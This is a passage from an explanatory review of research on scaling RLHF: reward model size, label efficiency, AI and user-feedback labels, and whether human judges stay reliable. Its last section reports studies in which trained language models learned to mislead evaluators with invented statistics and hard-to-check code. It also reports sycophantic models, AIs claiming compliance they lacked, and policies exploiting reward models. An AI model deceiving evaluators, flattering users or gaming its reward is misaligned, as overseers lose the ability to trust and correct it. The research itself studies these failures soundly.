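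More relevant comparisons help, but slowly. The researchers further trained some models on three ordinary preference datasets, either directly or after training on the forum votes. The table shows how often these models agreed with Chatbot Arena's visitors, after the correction for style.

| Comparisons in further training | 7B | 7B, votes first | 72B | 72B, votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
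| 100,000 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

A model ten times larger was 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate, and starting with 15 million votes added 0.6 to 1.9 points. Going from 7,000 comparisons to 800,000 added 1.9 to 3.4 points, although the datasets also differ in quality. Because people disagree, the highest possible accuracy is well below 100%, but nobody knows exactly what it is.

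In the best-of-n experiments, Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and the results depended on the test. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is told to value concise answers, the selected responses kept improving as the reward models were trained on more votes, up to 10 million. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is only asked which answer people would prefer, the largest model's selections were best after 600,000 votes.

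They also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy twice, each time with a different reward model, one of which had first learned from the forum votes. The policy trained with that reward model did better on all eight tests. It scored 78.1 for creative writing, against 73.5 for the other. So the votes seem to have helped with a very subjective task, even though they had not reduced the loss on subjective comparisons. However, this is only one pair of training runs, and an AI judge scored the writing.

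### Reward models trained without human comparisons

Forum votes are at least human judgements. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start with data that involves no judgement of quality at all. Their method, POLAR, takes two responses to a prompt from one language model, A₁ and A₂, and a third response, B, from a different model. The reward model looks at two responses at a time and learns to give a higher score when both come from the same model:

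$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B)\big)$$

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. People rank responses only after this step, three for each prompt. The reward model is given the best response as a reference and learns to score the second-best above the worst. During policy training, the policy gets a high reward for responses that resemble a reference answer. A person or a strong language model has to supply this answer for every prompt, whereas ordinary reward models don't need one.

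Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the first task and found that the loss closely followed two power laws. With N for the number of parameters and C for the amount of computation, they are

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce the loss by about 9%, and ten times as much computation reduces it by about 8%. The improvements are slow but predictable. However, the loss measures how well the reward model identifies which responses come from the same language model, and its ability to predict human preferences need not improve at the same rate. The final versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well.

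The reward models differed in how well they trained policies. The table gives average scores on 20 tests, along with results for a version of the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model.

| Policy | Before RLHF | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
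| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The larger POLAR model was much better for Llama and the larger Qwen policy, but hardly better for the other two policies. The comparison with WorldPM is not quite fair, because only POLAR used reference answers. But these answers cannot fully explain the difference, because training the InternLM3 policy simply to imitate them left its average at 56.4.

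Held-out comparisons also did not show how much the first stage of reward model training mattered. Reward models that skipped this stage still predicted human preferences well, but the InternLM3 policy averaged 59.5 when trained with the smaller one and 60.8 with the larger.

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) collect no preference labels. They cut mathematical web text into passages, split each passage in two, and train a reward model to score the true continuation above the continuations of other passages. A batch of 32 passages provides 992 comparisons at almost no cost. Training on up to 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) raised scores on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and by up to 16.1 points on its maths questions. These gains use the best scores at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

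Training reward models with a small penalty on extreme scores raised the gain on RewardBench 2 only modestly, from 6.4 to 7.7 points. The penalty made a bigger difference in best-of-n sampling on school maths problems. Without it, the reward model's choices got worse as n grew and eventually became worse than picking at random, whereas with it they improved and then levelled off.

The results of policy training were less impressive than the benchmark scores. One Llama policy with 3 billion parameters improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, when its reward came from a model trained on web text. Before that training, the reward model was a capable language model with a randomly initialised output layer, and using it in that state still raised the policy's score to 39.9%. Across two policies and two maths tests, training the reward model on web text added only 0.7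 to 2.1 percentage points.

Fan and colleagues also used two reward models from the Skywork series, trained on 26 million carefully selected comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and the 3-billion-parameter model scores 74.7. Yet the smaller model produced the better policy in three of four cases, by up to 2 points.

### Larger policies

The main evidence that RLHF scales badly comes from Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained policies from the GLM family of language models, with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests shrank from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. The gain also shrank as the policy grew with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the decline can't be due only to the reward model being smaller than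 the policy.

Larger policies start with higher scores and have less room to improve, which accounts for some of the decline. The 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of about 32% on these tests, so its gain of 4.4 points eliminated 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, which would have eliminated the same share only if it had started at about 71%. That seems too high for a 2024 model on tests that included graduate-level science and difficult programming, so the benefit probably shrank even as a share of the initial errors. Gao and colleagues had also found that the larger of their two policies gained less.

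The reward model in these experiments learned from human comparisons for chat, but for maths and code it learned from labels marking each answer as right or wrong. The shrinking gains on reasoning tests are therefore evidence about learned rewards in general, and only indirectly about comparisons.

A larger reward model helped with reasoning. The smallest policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before RLHF. Training with four responses per prompt raised the average to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. With 16 responses per prompt, the averages were 53.0 and 53.6, so quadrupling the responses added only 0.1 points for the larger reward model. Another reinforcement learning algorithm gave very similar results.

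On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted the noise in people's preferences. This is their most relevant result for learning from human comparisons, and the most discouraging.

The trained policies also improved much less than best-of-n selection with the reward models. Selection kept giving better answers as n increased, but the policies did not learn to produce answers of that quality on the first attempt. The reward models could evidently recognise good answers among those the original policy wrote. The gap may come from how reinforcement learning uses the scores, or from the scores becoming less accurate as the policy changes. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

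The POLAR results suggest that the benefit doesn't have to shrink as policies get larger. With the 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, the smaller Qwen2.5 policy gained 5.4 points and the larger one gained 4.1. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, both gained about 6, even though the larger policy had started almost 10 points higher. These results fit the idea that larger policies need better reward models, but two policies are not enough to establish a trend, and reference answers may have made the reward more reliable.

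### More prompts and longer training

A developer who has a reward model can train the policy on new prompts without buying more labels. If the policy kept improving, the cost of the labels would matter less as training grew. Hou and colleagues tried this with more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly at first and then hardly changed.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance trained policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters on a million prompts. Adding 5 million more prompts did not improve the results. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then slowly fell, as in the smaller experiments on overoptimisation.

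To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards for the new prompts. A score of 0.5 meant that the reward model rated the policy's response as equal to a strong reference answer, and about 90% of the new prompts scored higher than that. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference. These responses contained patterns that the reward model overrated, and the problem was more common and more severe at higher scores. Training on such prompts mostly teaches the policy to exploit the reward model.

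How long training remained useful depended on the type of reward. Scores rose throughout training on tasks such as coding, where a program could check the answer. They rose until about step 2,800 when a reward model compared the response with a known correct answer, and peaked at about step 2,100 when the reward depended on a model of human preferences. Each type of reward covered different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the difference. Still, one would expect this order if preference rewards are the easiest to exploit.

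Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards and began training with coding and maths. This raised the overall test score by 1.1 to 1.4 points over training on the original prompts, and it helped the larger policy at least as much as the smaller one. Human evaluators also gave the larger policy a higher overall score, 67.6 instead of 64.4, but the improvements in creative writing and following instructions were not statistically significant. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

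Even at this scale, the total effect of RLHF was modest. Shen and colleagues report that their trained policy was only about as good as using a reward model to pick the best of five responses from the original policy. With the trained policy, though, users don't have to wait or pay for five responses each time.

### Images and video

The most consistent gains from larger reward models come from image and video generation. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), also at ByteDance, trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Given two images for the same prompt, the reward model predicts whether the second is better, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". Human evaluators then rated how well the trained generators' images matched their prompts. The table shows these ratings for two generators, along with the reward models' accuracy on two sets of held-out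 comparisons, one similar to their training data and one from other sources.

| Reward model | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, other data | FLUX.1 | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

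Seedream improved with every increase in the size of the reward model, while FLUX got more than half of its total gain with the smallest one. Video generation also improved with larger reward models. In text-to-video generation, evaluators' net preference for the trained generator over the original (the share who preferred it minus the share who preferred the original) rose from 28% with the smallest reward model to 49% with the largest.

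A reward model's accuracy on data from other sources predicted these results better than its accuracy on data similar to its training data. The 4-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one on similar data but more accurate on data from other sources, and Seedream was much better when trained with the larger model.

Wu and colleagues also believe that larger reward models are harder to exploit, because their rewards stayed more varied late in training. This evidence is indirect, since varied rewards don't prove that high-scoring images are good. The human scores are more convincing, but they mostly measure whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, such as the right number of objects. The researchers leave beauty to future work, so their results don't contradict the flat trend for subjective preferences in the WorldPM experiments.

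Wu and colleagues' results on policy size look quite different from those of Hou and colleagues. When the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, Seedream gained 3.2 points, while a version with a fifth of its parameters gained 1.8. However, Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and enlarged the policy, whereas Wu and colleagues enlarged the reward model and compared how much each policy benefited. Both results could hold if a larger policy needs a larger reward model to perform as well as it can. In that case, a developer who doubles the size of the policy will also have to pay for more computation to score its responses, but not necessarily for more labels.

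## Experiments on getting more from each human label

When extra labels bring little improvement, a developer can try to learn more from each one. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this by changing when comparisons were made and which responses were compared.

### Four ways to collect labels

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human comparisons, simulated the human labels. It scored two responses to a prompt and picked one at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the lower-scoring one. The 200,000 training prompts covered subjects from coding to summarisation, and each prompt got one label.

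Three of the four procedures are offline, periodic and online RLHF, which differ in how often the judge sees responses from the latest policy. In the periodic version, each round lasts 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 labels. After each round, the researchers retrain the reward model and policy from their original starting points, using all the labels so far. Shorter rounds work better but require more retraining.

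The online procedure updates the reward model and the policy after each batch, without restarting training. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two chosen at random. The updated reward model then scores all 16, and the policy learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as well as from the labelled pair. The policy then trains on another 64 prompts that the judge never sees. The last procedure, information-directed exploration, works in much the same way but selects which two of the 16 responses to send to the judge instead of picking them at random.

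The saving in labels doesn't seem to come from generating far more text. The online procedures generate 32 responses per label and the offline one about four, so 20,000 online labels require 640,000 responses and 200,000 offline labels require about 800,000.

### A small nudge against collapse

Earlier online methods tended to improve and then collapse. Reverting to an earlier policy or training more slowly limited the damage but produced worse policies. Asghari and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding a small positive number to the training signal.

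When the policy learns from a response Y and an alternative Y′, the strength of the update is

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the judge prefers Y, and ε is the nudge. A positive value makes Y more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. The policy learns from each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7, then without the nudge the better response gets +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. With a nudge of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they would get +0.25 and −0.15.

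This may help because making a bad response less likely doesn't determine what the policy will produce instead. Some of the probability can go to responses that nobody has judged, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example for DPO. With the nudge, training works harder to raise the probability of good responses than to lower that of bad ones, so more of the probability stays on responses the policy already produces.

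The researchers also tried updating the policy directly on the labels, with no reward model. This did better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than their online method.

### Choosing the most informative pair

Choosing which pairs to label requires an estimate of where the reward model might be wrong. Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 members to the reward model. Every member uses the same 9-billion-parameter network to process the response, then adds together the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. With training, the members' scores converge for the kinds of response that the judge has compared, but the random networks make the scores differ for unfamiliar ones. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

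Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. Each member z predicts the probability that the judge will prefer Y to Y′, and the system picks the pair with the largest variance in these predictions:

$$\max_{Y,\,Y'} \ \operatorname{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(Y \succ Y')\,\big]$$

Variance measures disagreement among the members' predictions, not how close the pair is. If all 100 members predict 50%, the pair is a toss-up but the variance is zero, and a label would provide little information. If half of them predict 10% and the other half 90%, the variance is 0.16, and the judge's answer is evidence for one half's prediction over the other's.

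In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

Christiano and colleagues also chose pairs by disagreement in 2017, which made the results worse in some tasks. Their ensemble had only three networks, so its estimate of the variance was much rougher.

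The researchers compared the procedures by win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At $1 per label, that would save about $180,000. The researchers estimated that earlier work had achieved gains of only two to five times. Periodic and online RLHF also beat offline RLHF, but by less, so both fresh labels and a good choice of pairs contributed.

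If people supplied the labels for this method, they would have to answer while training runs. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. This would take about 26 hours if enough raters were always available and each comparison took five minutes, but six years with one delivery a week, as in the contracts Lambert describes.

### The projection to a billion labels

Asghari and colleagues also projected that their method would achieve with 1 million labels what offline RLHF would achieve with 1 billion. They fitted the same formula to the win rates of both methods:

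$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The share of comparisons the trained policy loses is 1 − w. Each doubling of the labels reduces this share by the same percentage, and a larger b means faster improvement.

The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each. The projection therefore extends the efficient method's curve to at least five times as many labels as the experiments had, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many.

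Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that would match any number of efficient ones:

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{a_{\text{eff}}}\right)^{b_{\text{eff}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

A small error in either exponent greatly changes the projected gain. Suppose that 20,000 efficient labels match exactly 200,000 offline ones, and that 1 million match 1 billion. Then 50 times as many efficient labels are worth 5,000 times as many offline ones, so the ratio of the two exponents is about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, 1 million efficient labels would match only about 230 million offline ones, and if it were 2.5, they would match about 3.5 billion.

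The projected gain also depends on the formula's assumption that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. Offline RLHF may level off well below that, because all its labels are for the starting policy's responses. It might then never match the efficient method's win rate, however many labels it had, and the gain would be infinite. If the efficient method levelled off instead, the gain would be much smaller than projected.

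Even a true thousandfold gain in label efficiency need not mean a much better policy. Suppose that each tenfold increase in labels raises the offline win rate by 3 percentage points. A method that wins 9 points more often with the same labels then has a thousandfold advantage, because extra offline labels help so little. If its labels cost $1 million, matching it offline would cost $1 billion. Nobody would spend that for 9 points, so the practical benefit is a somewhat better policy for $1 million rather than a saving of $999 million. Aouad and colleagues' square-root-log rule leads to a similar conclusion, although it doesn't cover methods that use earlier answers to choose later pairs.

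The same simulator provided the labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would score well, and a more efficient method might learn to exploit them faster. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that the simulated preferences would be complex, like people's. That makes the tenfold result more credible, but it doesn't replace a test with human raters. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also considers the measured gain solid within the simulator and the thousandfold projection much less certain.

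### Other tests of choosing pairs

Some of the same researchers had tried a simpler version two years earlier in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They used uncertainty to choose comparisons and reached high performance with far fewer of them. They updated only the reward model, not the language model.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that actively selecting pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing them at random. They tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using online DPO and several AI judges. Their system first selected the prompts on which the policy's responses were most uncertain, then selected the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in the policy's implied scores. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

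Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse in general ability. When the smallest Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with random pairs and a safety-focused judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points. With active selection, it hardly changed. The size of the drop varied widely between runs, because some collapsed and others didn't. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

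These results don't directly contradict the DeepMind experiment. Oh et al. tested only one selection method, which had no separate reward model and no ensemble to estimate uncertainty. It favoured pairs that were already very different according to the policy, while the DeepMind method favoured pairs on which ensemble members disagreed. But the results show that selecting pairs isn't always better than sampling them at random.

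*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had more success with pairs that differ widely in quality. For each prompt, each of 30 language models from 12 families wrote a response. An ensemble estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. One of the paper's two new methods picked the pair in which one response had the highest plausible chance of beating the other. An AI judge then compared only those two. With as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, the resulting datasets matched or beat those built with fixed ways of choosing pairs, both for training reward models and for training policies with DPO.

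The pool of responses may explain part of the difference from the results of Oh and colleagues. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent responses and some terrible ones, so choosing carefully among them can have a large effect. Sixteen responses from one policy are much more alike. Saving labels this way also takes extra computing, because the 30 models have to write 30 responses for each label.

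A policy can also look for informative comparisons while it trains. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe each pair of responses by a list of numerical features, ψ, taken from the language model. They then give the policy a bonus for pairs unlike those in earlier comparisons:

$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

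V measures how thoroughly earlier comparisons have covered each combination of features, and γ sets the size of the bonus. After 100 comparisons whose two options differ in the same way, the bonus for another one is about a tenth of what it was after the first, ignoring a small constant in V. The method outperformed several earlier exploration methods on benchmarks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports that choosing which comparisons to label improved reward model accuracy and best-of-n sampling.

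### Labels from AI systems

A cheaper option is to have a language model make the comparisons. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found that AI labels produced about as good a policy as human labels for summarisation and dialogue.

A more recent paper from a Chinese company, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), measured how often different kinds of label agreed with carefully checked human ones. The comparison favoured human labels, or at least AI labels guided by them.

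| Source of the labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

AI labels did worst on their own but best when the language models also saw similar pairs that people had already judged. This combination did better than people working without AI tools. However, the people who made the checked labels had used AI tools, which may have made their answers more like an AI's.

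Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on data filtered in different ways. Filtering by AI alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good answer should contain, they improved it by 1.1 points, and with search engines and AI assistants as well, by 3.2 points. Better tools may therefore help more than additional labels, though they make each label slower to produce.

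### Forty million pairs and fewer than twenty annotators

These tests were part of a project to build a very large preference dataset without a correspondingly large human workforce. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million existing pairs, many unreliably labeled, from more than 40 public sources.

In the first stage, annotators checked a varied set of pairs under strict rules, such as using a search engine to check facts and having a language model run any code. The researchers then tested a reward model on these pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they looked up as many as eight similar, unchecked pairs. They looked up fewer where the model was right, and only one where it was right and very confident. A group of language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar ones with human labels. The researchers used the new labels to train the next reward model, and repeated the cycle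 for a total of eight rounds.

The second stage used no further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They then used this model, the language models, and the best reward model from the first stage to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. In a test on random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed. The final dataset had 26 million pairs.

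The table shows average scores on reward model benchmarks during the first stage of an earlier version of the project.

| Data used | Start | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Also with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

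More data was useful mainly after people had helped filter it. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would have cost about $8,000 to $80,000, although the researchers didn't charge for their own time. The estimate leaves out the human labels already in the public datasets that the first stage used.

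Higher benchmark scores don't guarantee better policies, as Malik and colleagues found, so Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on four tests of chat and instruction following.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Older 27B reward model | New 8B reward model | Developer's own chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 34.4 | 40.9 | 40.2 |
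| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 49.0 | 52.3 | 51.2 |

The new reward model was smaller than the older one but produced better policies. Both policies slightly outperformed the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba had released. An older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters made the Llama policy worse, lowering its average to 31.6. These results are good evidence that the new data improved the policy as well as the benchmark scores. But they don't show how much of the improvement came from the human labels, because the researchers didn't train a policy with a reward model from the AI-only data.

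### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Chatbot users often reveal whether an answer was good, for example by thanking the chatbot, pointing out a mistake or asking the same question again. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on this kind of feedback from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% gave no clear feedback on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the messages by how satisfied the user seemed, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. Removing the unclear cases left 186,000 rated responses.

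Since each response has its own rating from 1 to 4, this method doesn't need pairs or the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model estimates the probability that the rating y is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these to get a score:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore on the same scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee.

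Some users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers used a language model to find and correct 572 of the resulting ratings, or 0.3% of the data. The 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy then rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on pairs where refusing was the better response, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where answering was better. Correcting a few hundred labels can evidently change how cautious a reward model is.

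Peng and colleagues also found that, among datasets of equal size, those with feedback from ten times as many users produced better reward models. This gives a company with millions of users an advantage over one that hires a small team of annotators.

The 8-billion-parameter version did well on tests of correctness. It scored 69.7% on the hardest part of a benchmark designed to mislead reward models with attractive formatting, while the best of the eight conventional reward models compared scored 62.8%. It was slightly worse than the best of those models at predicting human preferences, scoring 62.5% against 64.6%. The comparison left out the newer Skywork models. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the 26-million-pair dataset scores 86.5% and 77.3% on the same two tests, so ordinary conversations cannot yet fully replace carefully checked labels.

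Peng and colleagues used their reward model to improve a policy, Llama 3.1 8B. They had the reward model choose the best and worst of several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. The policy's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when the responses came from its latest version, but only to 58.6 when they all came from the starting policy. A conventional reward model raised the average to 60.4 using responses from the latest version. The largest gains, about 8 points each, were on two tests of open-ended answers.

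Nobody labeled any pairs for this experiment, though the researchers checked samples of the AI's ratings by hand. They didn't try reinforcement learning, which they considered too expensive and too difficult to keep stable, so their results don't show how well a reward learned from users' reactions would hold up if a policy were trained against it for much longer.

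## Studies of whether human comparisons stay reliable on hard tasks

Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold reduction in labels using a simulated judge that made random mistakes. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that most people share, which may become more common as the work gets harder to judge.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose each judge picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, and the judges' mistakes are independent. The majority of three judges is then right with probability

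$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Adding judges pushes this towards 100%.

Now suppose the judges share a weakness. On four-fifths of the pairs, each judge is right 80% of the time. On the remaining fifth, the worse response has a feature that appeals to most people, such as a confident tone, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. A single judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but voting helps much less.

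| Judges voting | Independent mistakes | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A large panel gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right. On the misleading pairs, however, a vote of 25 judges is right about 2% of the time, much less often than a single judge.

Fitting a reward model to many similar pairs is much like taking a vote. With enough labels, the reward model learns to reward a confident tone. Training then makes the policy sound more confident, so misleading pairs become more common. If their share rose from a fifth to three-fifths, a single judge's accuracy would fall to 50% and the 25-judge panel's to 41%.

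In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to tell whether an AI system had followed its instructions or only claimed to. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The task was designed to be hard, and the volunteers saw only the text, which may not have contained enough evidence for anyone to answer correctly. If so, adding more volunteers would not have helped.

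### Confidence and flattery

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone misleads people. They had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark particular kinds of error. People marked fewer factual errors in the assertive responses than those responses contained. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's responses more assertive.

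In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's own views. In further experiments, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. However, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the human experiments used responses from a model that had been told to deceive people. The experiments therefore show that people can fall for flattery, but not how often ordinary training would produce flattery that convincing. Still, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too agreeable.

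### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF trains a policy to mislead people when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a policy was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a policy wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that puzzle, 34 on average.

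Both policies had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made with no time limit, and the other on visitors' choices at Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the programming reward on how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

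The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer was generated before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
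|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of more of them. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than chance. A vote among many such evaluators would probably have been wrong even more often.

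Carelessness does not explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and tested them a little more. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people either.

The policies had learned to avoid the signs of error evaluators look for. Before training, the reading policy sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The programming policy wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own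 tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One program that did so passed only 27% of the full tests. The equivalent program from before training passed 58% but failed the first test a student wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true standard of correctness. These policies gave correct answers more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

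The time limits make the result less general. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so readers given three minutes could only search it for relevant parts. That limit may still be generous compared with ordinary preference data, since Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced judgements often take about one minute. The programming reward also depended only on two easy tests, so a policy could learn little else from it. The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to RLHF in practice because its reward came from ordinary human comparisons.

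The evaluators judged single answers, while RLHF usually relies on comparisons. A second answer might expose a mistake by contradicting the first, or it might give the evaluator a more persuasive mistake to choose. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely. Both policies were also very small by current standards.

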